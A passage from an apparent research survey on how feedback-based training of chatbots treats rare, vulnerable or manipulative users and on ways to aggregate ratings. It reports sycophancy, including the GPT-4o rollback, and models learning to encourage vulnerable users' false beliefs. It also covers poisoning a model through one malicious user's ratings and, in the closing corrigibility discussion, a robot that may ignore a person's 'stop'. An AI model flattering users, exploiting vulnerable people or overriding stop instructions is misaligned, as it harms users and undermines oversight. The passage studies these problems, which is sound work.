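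These recommenders learned about each user separately, so an unusual weakness would not protect a user. The model is simple, though, and the negative value depends on what else the user could have done with her time. Someone with nothing better to do would lose less, or might even gain. Gorman and Armstrong also gave the aligned system the user's true preferences, which no real recommender has.

### Vulnerable users of real assistants

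Developers have begun to publish figures on users who might be vulnerable in this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of warning sign. The last column multiplies the weekly shares by 800 million, the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that October.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
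|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These shares are 13 to 29 times smaller than the 2% in the experiment. But if the number of examples matters more than the share, each group is large enough for training to detect.

The estimates are rough. Some users appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that detecting such rare signs inevitably produces false alarms. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others, about 59% of the users it flagged would be false alarms.

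Signs of distress also don't show that a user is gameable. A person in crisis may give a thumbs down to a reply that encourages a delusion, while someone who shows no distress may enjoy being misled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are as likely as others to be deceived by it.

OpenAI also built tests around these rare users, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An August 2025 version of its GPT-5 model followed the company's guidelines in 27% of them, and the version it released in October did so in 92%. The low first score shows that a test can reveal many failures when it includes cues that general tests leave out, but not that training on ratings caused them.

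Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how users rate potentially harmful conversations. The Anthropic-led team first used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgments or lead her to act against her values. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable. At least moderate potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

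The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it.

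Those last users are the closest real counterpart to the gameable users in the simulations. A developer that trained on their ratings would reward the chatbot for confirming false beliefs. Regret is a weak safeguard, because a user may give a drafted message a thumbs up, send it, and regret it only a day later.

However, a user's rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a more careful reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users often asked for verdicts and scripts themselves and accepted them with little resistance. Claude may have given these users what they wanted without having learned to single them out. The proportion of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the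 users had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

The study's descriptions of typical conversations also need some caution, because Anthropic warns in the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that its analysis tool sometimes "assumes the worst" when it summarises groups of conversations. This affects the descriptions more than the rates, which come from a separate classification with an option for "none". In a check, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating.

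Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits their results, but a handful of cases can't show that the training was responsible.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to select the best one. A preference model is a reward model that predicts which reply people would prefer, and this one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. If it rewarded disempowerment, it should have selected disempowering replies more often when it had more replies to choose from, but the rate did not change substantially.

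This preference model didn't strongly encourage disempowering replies, but it didn't discourage them either. It wasn't trained on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which might have encouraged such replies more. The result is also an average over artificial prompts, which could hide targeting of vulnerable users. To detect targeting, a developer would have to compare replies to the same request with and without cues that the user is vulnerable, before and after training on ratings.

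## How a few users can change the policy for everyone

In the experiment with 2% gameable users, the chatbot became harmful to those users and stayed helpful to the rest. But a few users can also change how a chatbot responds to everyone by giving extreme ratings, rating far more often than others, or rating topics that hardly anyone else rates.

### Extreme ratings

Suppose 100 users rate the detailed answer on a scale with no limits. The 95 typical users give it +1 and the 5 atypical users give it −100. The mean is

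(95 × 1 + 5 × (−100)) / 100 = −4.05

A system that maximises the mean rating would therefore stop giving detailed answers, although 95% of users like them. A rating below −19 from each of the five would have been enough. Stopping is right if detailed answers really are a hundred times as bad for these five people as they are good for each of the others, but wrong if the five exaggerated or simply use large numbers, and the ratings are the same in both cases.

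Most chatbot users give thumbs ratings or choose between paired responses, so they can't enter a score of −100. Extreme values can still appear when a developer fits a separate reward function to each person and averages the functions, because the Bradley–Terry model treats perfectly consistent choices as a sign of a very strong preference.

A single paired choice can matter more than its share of the data suggests. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, from the data of the chatbot comparison site Arena changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the model that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker one. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley–Terry fit. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. The two leaders must have been nearly tied,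 though, and the experiment concerned a ranking, not a trained policy.

### Frequent raters

Most people rarely rate a chatbot's answers. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a paper about a public chatbot from Meta, found that users rated only about 7% of its replies. If 950 typical users rate 7% of their replies and 50 atypical users rate all of theirs, the atypical users supply 43% of the feedback. Users' ratings may also be a poor guide to what others think. Paid workers who reviewed ratings from BlenderBot's users disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes.

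Frequent raters can change the result without giving extreme ratings. In the earlier example of feedback about head injuries, a 21% share was enough for atypical users to make the shared reward favour brief answers.

### Topics that few people rate

A few users may supply nearly all the feedback on a neglected topic, even if they don't rate unusually often. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a single malicious user could achieve this way. The simulated user could write prompts and rate the replies, but could not write the replies or edit the training data. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies. The malicious user supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, the public dataset that Poddar and colleagues also used.

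One aim was to make the model treat a fictional animal as real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious examples all pushed the model in the same direction, while the ordinary feedback was mostly about other subjects and so didn't counteract them.

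The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the fictional animal and the financial news, it went back to its original answers in most of the experiments. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was an exception, as the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended solutions after training on 200 malicious examples. This was perhaps because it could already write such code, and training only had to make it more likely to do so. Training with DPO instead of KTO also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Commercial products may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

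Honest raters can also have a large influence when there are few raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), researchers removed the raters who contradicted themselves most from a set of judgements about harm. When each prompt had only a small sample of raters, removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used those traits to screen out these raters in advance.

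Behaviour learned in a narrow setting can spread beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. The company had trained ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who selected it, and the reward for this personality happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

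OpenAI applied this reward only to Nerdy answers, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. Reusing the model's own answers as training data can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Although the reward came from OpenAI's own training signals and not from users' votes, the case shows that a reward applied to a small share of conversations can change how the model behaves in the others.

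### The GPT-4o rollback

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had changed ChatGPT's behaviour even towards users who had never rated anything. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on 25 April. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

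The update combined the reward signal based on thumbs ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company still considered thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

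A small group of users also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update, which they had tried and seemed to like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It later planned an additional test phase for people who want to give feedback, although these volunteers may not be typical users either.

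None of this shows that unusual users caused the problem. If most people tend to reward flattery, ratings from a representative sample would have had the same effect, and limiting each person's influence wouldn't have helped.

### Medians, caps and one vote each

When a few people do cause the problem, a developer can combine ratings in a way that limits their influence. The table compares five rules. In the first two situations, the other 95 users each give one rating of +1. In the third, they don't rate at all.

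| Rule | 5 users rate −100 once each | 5 users rate −1 twenty times each | Only the 5 users rate, −100 once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | −4.05 | −0.03 | −100 |
| Median of all ratings | +1 | −1 | −100 |
| Mean, with ratings capped at one point either way | +0.9 | −0.03 | −1 |
| Same cap, but averaging each user's ratings first | +0.9 | +0.9 | −1 |
| Score starts at 0, and each user can move it by at most 0.01 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.05 |

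The median and the cap both limit the effect of extreme ratings, but five people can still outvote the rest by rating more often. Averaging each user's ratings first prevents this, if the developer can tell which ratings come from the same person. If nobody else rates a topic, only the last rule keeps the score close to its starting point.

That rule is a simplified version of an idea in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), which studies how to combine scores when each person rates only a few items. Its algorithm limits how far any one voter can move the result, but a tighter limit means that more voters are needed before the result reflects what they unanimously want. Under the last rule in the table, 20 users who all rate an answer +1 would raise its score only to 0.2, and raising it to 1 would take 100 users.

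The median has different drawbacks. It would remain at +1 even if 49 of the 100 users rated the answer −100. It also doesn't account for how accurate each person has been. If three people estimate that 50%, 60% and 90% of users would prefer an answer, the median is 60%, even if the third person has been right every time before. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that because of this, the median's average error may never shrink to zero, even when everyone is honest.

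### Raters with a reason to exaggerate

People who understand how a system combines their feedback may misreport what they want. Suppose five users tell an assistant how long its answers should be, and they actually want 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. If the assistant uses the mean, it writes 210 words. The user who wants 400 can get that by asking for 1,350. If it uses the median, it writes 200 words, and she can't get a longer answer by asking for more.

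A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as offering each person a menu that depends only on the others' reports, then choosing that person's favourite item from it. In the median example, the other four reports give the last user a menu of lengths from 100 to 200 words, and she gets 200, the length closest to what she wants.

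When ordinary pooling ranks answers by Borda count, users can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red won with 7 points to blue's 6. If two of the three people who liked blue best had falsely ranked red last, red would have dropped to 5 points and blue would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. That rule would have picked blue from the honest rankings.

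People can also manipulate a system that fits a reward function to each person and averages them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, to which the table adds concrete labels. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

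| | Average reward of A | Average reward of B | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters are honest | 0.5 | 0.375 | A |
| First rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.25 | 0.375 | B |

The first rater raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by lying, which lowers the second rater's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one lying rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are.

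Complete protection can also make the policy much worse. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best policy. With 1,000 raters, it may achieve only one thousandth of the best possible result. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person might disagree with everyone else, and the two options might be almost worthless to everyone.

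Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth, and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it selects the policy with the best worst-case result across all plausible sets of medians. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This requires that her comparisons cover a broad range of answers and that the system can adjust each feature independently, which would be hard for detail and length, for instance.

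The method approaches the best average reward as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but part of its error bound is multiplied by the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The proof also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as more people take part. In the example with ratings of +1 and −100, the median would stay at +1 and the mean at −4.05 however many people joined in the same proportions.

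Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse two methods that are strategyproof under their assumptions. One holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face and counts only which answer each person prefers. People gain nothing by exaggerating, but a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. The other, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and does what she says she wants. She has no reason to lie, because her report matters only if the system picks her.

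In the population of 1,000 users, random dictatorship would choose brief answers 5% of the time. A single model can match this on average by giving everybody a brief answer 5% of the time. Training usually amplifies majorities, but ordinary pooling would also give this result if people always chose what they prefer, each person supplied the same share of the ratings on every question, and the model gave answers in proportion to the votes.

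### Finding a minority without labels

A developer who sees unusual ratings may want to know whether they come from careless individuals or from a group with its own wishes. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) look for such groups using only the users' choices. Every user compares the same pairs of behaviours. The method calculates a weight for each user from the pattern of agreement between users, then takes a weighted vote. Reliable members of the majority get high weights, while people who answer at random get weights near zero.

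In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users with varying error rates, the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority about 90% of the time, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. Chhan and colleagues then simulated 15 users of a one-legged robot, 11 who wanted it to move forward fast and 4 who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero. With groups of 110 and 40 users, a standard clustering method found both without a preset number of groups. Separate votes within each group then gave the wrong answer on about 1% of comparisons for the minority and none for the majority.

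Separating the groups matters because a negative weight reverses a person's vote. If the developer kept using the combined vote, a minority member's choice of a higher jump would count against jumping.

Later in training, the robot had learned to move fast and jump high at the same time. Both groups then preferred the same behaviours, so the method found only one group. Whether the method detects a minority therefore depends on which behaviours people compare.

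All the users were simulated, and the minority made up 27% of them, so the test provides little evidence about a group of 5%. Each user also had to judge every pair, which few chatbot users would do. Parisi and colleagues, who developed the weights in 2014, used them to detect "cartels", small groups that try to steer a result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same word for any minority that consistently disagrees with the majority, and the weights can't show whether its members are manipulating the result or honestly want something else.

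## Remedies and their costs

Even when a developer has identified a minority and believes its members are sincere, pooled training still gives most of the weight to everyone else. Medians and caps protect the majority from a few raters, counterfactual corrections stop a system from steering what it learns, and the sign estimator favours the more popular answer, but none of these makes a rare user's wishes count for more. A developer can do that by weighting rare groups more heavily or keeping several reward functions side by side. The system can also check whether it can interpret a user's feedback at all, and query her if it can't.

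### Giving rare groups more weight

Inverse-frequency weighting divides each person's feedback by their group's share of the population, so that every group has the same total weight. With 95% typical and 5% atypical users, one atypical vote counts as much as 19 typical ones. In the example where typical users prefer the detailed answer by 0.5 and atypical users prefer the brief one by 20, this weighting would reduce how often the policy gives the detailed answer from 81% to 4%.

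Weighting raises the average reward here, but the weights don't reflect the strength of each group's preferences. If the atypical users preferred brief answers by a reward difference of only 2, weighting would still cut the share of detailed answers to 11%, even though detailed answers would then have the higher average reward.

Weighting also magnifies noise. Suppose 10,000 users vote once each, including 500 from a group that makes up 5% of the population and 10 from a group that makes up 0.1%. The uncertainty of a group's average shrinks with the square root of its size, so the average for the 10 is about seven times as uncertain as the average for the 500. If each group is evenly split, the standard errors are 16 and 2 percentage points. If these two groups and the remaining 9,490 users are weighted equally, ten people determine a third of the result, and one of them can move it by 3.3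 percentage points by changing her vote. The weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 88 unweighted votes.

A model may also serve a group badly for reasons other than the group's size. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts each group's weight during training. After each example, the algorithm raises the weight of the group that supplied it, with a larger increase if the model predicted the group's choice badly, and then rescales all the weights. A group whose choices the model keeps predicting badly therefore gains influence, whatever its size.

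On simulated data, this method gave the worst-served group better results than either ordinary training or inverse-size weighting. Its advantage over inverse-size weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting had no effect because all the weights were equal.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Adaptive weights improved the results for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gaps between countries. Judging by the order in which the paper lists them, the two worst-served countries were Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data of the five. Giving more weight to countries with less data would have reduced Japan's influence. The model already did badly on Egypt and Japan before preference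 training.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group may be too conservative and may lower average performance. They offer a parameter for balancing that group's performance against the average, but leave open how to set it. Their model also received the country each question came from as input, so it could learn to answer differently for each country, whereas a single policy for everybody would have to favour some groups over others where they disagree.

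### Letting the worst-off group decide

Max-min training makes that choice by always siding with the worst-off group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort users into groups by their choices and fit a reward function to each group. They then look for the policy that maximises

(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy in that group's favour. Chakraborty and colleagues take this rule from egalitarian theories of social choice, which judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

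The formula doesn't include any group's share of the population, so a group of any size can determine the policy. But to find the worst-off group, the developer has to compare levels of reward between groups, and paired choices show only the differences in reward between options within each group. The table gives the results for the example with preferences of 0.5 and 20 under two equally defensible choices of where to set zero reward, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

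| What counts as zero | Typical users' reward (detailed, brief) | Atypical users' reward (detailed, brief) | Max-min policy gives the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred answer | 0.5, 0 | 0, 20 | 98% of the time |
| Each group's preferred answer | 0, −0.5 | −20, 0 | 2% of the time |

Changing the zero point reverses the policy. In each row, the policy mixes the two answers so that both groups have the same expected reward. In the top row, an occasional brief answer is enough to bring atypical users level with everyone else, while in the bottom row, even an occasional detailed answer makes atypical users the worst-off group.

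The percentages stay the same whether atypical users make up 5% of the population or one person in a million. In the bottom row, if one of a million users is atypical, she gains 19.5 compared with a policy of always answering in detail. The other 999,999 lose 0.49 each, or about 488,000 in total.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on film reviews, where 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this test didn't require a trade-off between the groups.

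In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with conflicting tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but with only 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. On one of the three datasets, policies trained on pooled data with the same 10-to-1 imbalance beat the starting model 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. Policies trained with the max-min method did so 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively.

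However, the max-min reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. A fairer comparison is therefore with pooled training on equal numbers, which scored 56% and 52%, a smaller gap. The test also used only 50 prompts, so it provides little evidence of how max-min training handles a group that is both badly served and rare.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that, under max-min training, the minority and majority groups fared similarly only once the minority's share reached about 20%. Max-min training gives a group the same influence however small it is, but the system has to learn what a tiny group wants from very few examples, so training follows a poor estimate of that group's wishes.

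One remedy is to learn a set of features from everyone's feedback and only a few weights from each group's own feedback. In a test on school maths problems, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted elaborate step-by-step reasoning, while both valued correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored about 0.4.

| Minority's share of the data | Max-min training | Max-min training with shared features |
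|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features across groups helped when the minority was small, but did slight harm once the minority had enough data of its own. Without sharing, the minority scored worse at 5% than at 1%, so a developer couldn't have predicted its score from its size. In a second task, on film reviews, sharing helped at every minority size from 1% to 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues designed both tasks so that the groups had something in common. Like the prototypes in PAL, the method can't describe a group whose wishes can't be expressed as a mix of the shared features.

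Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. One bound on the number of comparisons sufficient to do this grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next worst-off, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by about 16.

A max-min policy guarantees nothing to groups that are slightly better off than the worst one. Brodkey and colleagues instead use a policy that can respond differently to different groups, and compare each group's result with the best that any fixed policy could do for that group. Their bound is tightest when a group's members share a favourite answer, so it would suit 50 users who all want brevity better than 50 who are unusual in different ways.

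The coffee experiment also shows how much a single shared policy can hurt some groups. Choosing among the four coffees at random gave the worst-off group a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning for the whole population raised the average reward but made several groups worse off, and the worst-off group's distortion rose to 1.28. But random choice isn't generally a good fallback. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. Two of the explanations were wrong, and random choice had a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the group-sensitive policy.

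### Keeping several reward functions

A developer can also postpone deciding whose wishes should win. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) keep a set of reward functions or policies, without knowing who belongs to which group. They look for Pareto-optimal candidates, meaning that no other candidate agrees with all the same comparisons and at least one more. They prove that if people's choices contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal.

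The search starts with random candidates and puts the recorded comparisons in a random order. It discards every candidate that doesn't match the first comparison, then every remaining one that doesn't match the second, and so on until one is left. If no remaining candidate matches a comparison, the search skips it. The search repeats this with new random orders to fill a pool of selected candidates, then changes them slightly at random and starts again.

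A rare group's candidate survives when one of the group's comparisons happens to come early. Suppose there are 950 votes for detail, 50 for brevity, and one candidate for each view. The first vote then decides each selection, as in a random dictatorship, except that the system keeps the winners of different selections side by side. In 100 selections, the brevity candidate wins about five times and has a 0.6% chance of never winning. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has a 90% chance of losing its candidate in the first round, after which only a lucky random change could bring it back. Noise can also preserve a candidate that nobody wants, when a typical user clicks carelessly.

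The set of reward functions can serve as a safeguard if the system scores each answer pessimistically. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the tenth percentile, which about 90% of the functions exceed. They tested this on jailbreak prompts, using the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the earlier experiment with pooled reward models. They compared it with distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that predicts a spread of possible rewards for each answer.

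| Method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward function | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pareto set, average score | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Pareto set, tenth percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Spread of rewards, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of rewards, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain in safety reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. These two standards are far more evenly represented in the data set than a majority of 95% and a minority of 5% would be. If the data set mirrored such a population, an answer that suited 95% of users and was disastrous for the rest would still get a good score at the tenth percentile. Using the first percentile would protect the 5%, but not a group of 0.1%. The developer's choice of percentile therefore determines how small a group can be and still affect the score, whereas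 max-min training sets no lower limit.

When a conversation has several steps, keeping whole reward functions has an advantage over keeping a separate spread of rewards for each answer. Suppose there are three replies, each worth 1 to half of the users and 0 to the other half. The first two please the same half, and the third pleases the other half. All three replies have the same spread of rewards. But giving the first and second provides half of the users with a total of 2 and the rest with 0, while giving the second and third provides every user with 1. A system can detect this difference only if it tracks which rewards come from the same reward function.

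To serve one user, the system still has to choose a policy from the set, so it needs some of her preferences first. In one simulation, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a sample 2% as large as the training data for each group. In a grid world where half of the users wanted a robot to take the upper door and half the lower one, their method found a good policy for both groups, while the comparison method learned only one route. Neither group was rare, however. The search also relies on random changes, which can be slower than the usual methods of training a neural network. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also recommends keeping groups' preferences separate while learning rewards, but its evidence comes from controlled data with a fixed set of clusters, not from a finished system in use.

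### Noticing that no type fits

All these methods assume that the developer can group people sensibly or that a suitable candidate exists. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot arm whose owner pushes it down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The designer did not include distance to the table among the things the owner might care about. An ordinary system would pick whichever of its hypotheses explains the push least badly and change its behaviour accordingly.

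Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer the rationality coefficient together with the reward function, instead of fixing it in advance. After each action by the person,

new P(reward function, coefficient) ∝ P(action | reward function, coefficient) × old P(reward function, coefficient)

If some reward function explains the user's actions, a high coefficient fits well. If none does, her actions look almost random under every reward function the robot considers, so only a low coefficient fits, and the robot can treat her push as weak evidence.

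This greatly reduces false certainty for the example user who wants detailed answers about work and brief ones about everything else. With the coefficient fixed at 2.2, her 55 detailed picks and 45 brief ones made the odds of type A 3.5 billion to 1. If the system also considers a coefficient of 0.2, her picks make that value about 4 × 10^17 times as probable as 2.2, and the odds of type A fall to 7.4 to 1.

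Her assistant hardly changes, though. At odds of 7.4 to 1, with the usual penalty, it still gives detailed answers 95% of the time. Lower confidence is useful only if the developer links it to another behaviour, such as asking a question. On its own, it may also lead a system to learn less from the people it models least accurately. A developer can't tell from a low coefficient whether someone is like this user or always wants detail and clicks carelessly.

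Bobu and colleagues point out another limit. Sometimes a person wants something outside the system's hypotheses, but one of them happens to explain her behaviour fairly well, so the system would be confident and wrong. For example, the choices of the user whose screen reader garbles tables look like a consistent preference for short answers. A richer set of hypotheses makes such accidental fits more likely. More varied feedback, such as her response to a long answer without a table, would eventually expose the mistake.

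A later approach is to try to identify which part of a person's wishes is unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot simulates people who care about a given feature of the task and people who ignore it, and learns how its uncertainty differs between them. It can then identify the features that a user's demonstrations left unclear, tell her what they are, and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account. Her response helps to show whether she is indifferent to a feature or had no chance to show her preference.

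*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead has the robot construct paired choices about the unclear features, so the person doesn't have to think of a suitable demonstration. It also separates unclear features from irrelevant ones, which seem important only because of chance correlations. Both methods work only if the relevant feature is on the robot's list, so a chatbot could ask about tables only if its designers had thought of them.

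*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals together to estimate uncertainty about a single reward function shared by all users. It has no user types, so it cannot record that conflicting feedback comes from two kinds of people.

### Asking, or falling back on a cautious default

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the system is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be and how much the question annoys people. Let a detailed answer be worth 1 to a typical user and −L to an atypical one. A question costs c, after which the system gives each user the right answer, worth 1. Then

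value of acting at once = 0.95 − 0.05L

value of asking = 1 − c

The system should ask when 0.05(1 + L) is greater than c. If c is 0.2, L must exceed 3 for a group that makes up 5% of users, 199 for a group that makes up 0.1%, and 199,999 for one user in a million. Unlike max-min training, this rule depends on both rarity and harm, but it needs an estimate of L, which paired choices alone can't provide.

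Some users won't reply to the question. A cautious default, such as a short summary with an offer to say more, might be worth 0.5 to everyone. It would then beat a detailed answer when L is greater than 9. If half the users in each group reply and the rest get the default, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.55. That is slightly better than giving everyone the default, and it beats giving the detailed answer at once when L is greater than 8. If fewer than 40% would reply, the system should skip the question and use the default whenever L is above 9.

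*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends this reasoning to the form of the question. The robot can ask for approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration, and it takes into account how much each would reveal, how much effort it would take and how likely a person is to respond. It also groups similar situations and always asks about at least one from each group, so it doesn't overlook a rare situation entirely. The method learned efficiently in four simulated tasks, but it assumes that every answer is accurate.

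The assumption that the system understands the user's reply matters for atypical users. If the system misunderstands an atypical user's reply with probability m and then gives her a detailed answer anyway, asking is worthwhile only when 0.05(1 − m)(1 + L) is greater than c. With m at one half and c at 0.2, L has to exceed 7, compared with 3 when the system always understands her. If the system always misunderstands her, asking is never worthwhile, however much she stands to lose.

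A system that allows for mistaken replies may also overrule a correct one. Suppose 10% of people in both groups give the wrong reply by accident, and a brief answer is worth 0 to a typical user. After a request for brevity, the chance that the user is atypical is only 32%, because most such requests come from typical users who replied by mistake. The system will therefore answer in detail if L is below 1.1. If atypical users make up 1% of the population, the chance falls to 8%, and the system will overrule the request whenever L is below 10. The rarer atypical users are, the larger L must be before the system follows their requests. Asking a second time would help if users' mistakes are independent.

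*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about assistance games, describes a similar problem with instructions to stop. In the simplest game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. If the person never makes mistakes and asking doesn't burden her, proposing is always at least as good as acting, because she will stop the robot only when stopping is better. If she wrongly says "stop" 10% of the time and the robot knows this, it may sometimes do better by ignoring her. If asking burdens her, the robot will sometimes act without asking. The post suggests asking only about small, simple actions, which people can judge more reliably, but a robot that asked permission for every small action, such as touching a cushion, would be useless.

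A commenter on the post argued that the main problem is a wrong model of human error, rather than the error itself, because a system with an exact model of a person's errors could correct for them. The author agreed that this was a severe problem and favoured methods that tolerate a wrong model, because no model of people will be perfect.

### Manipulators and sincere minorities

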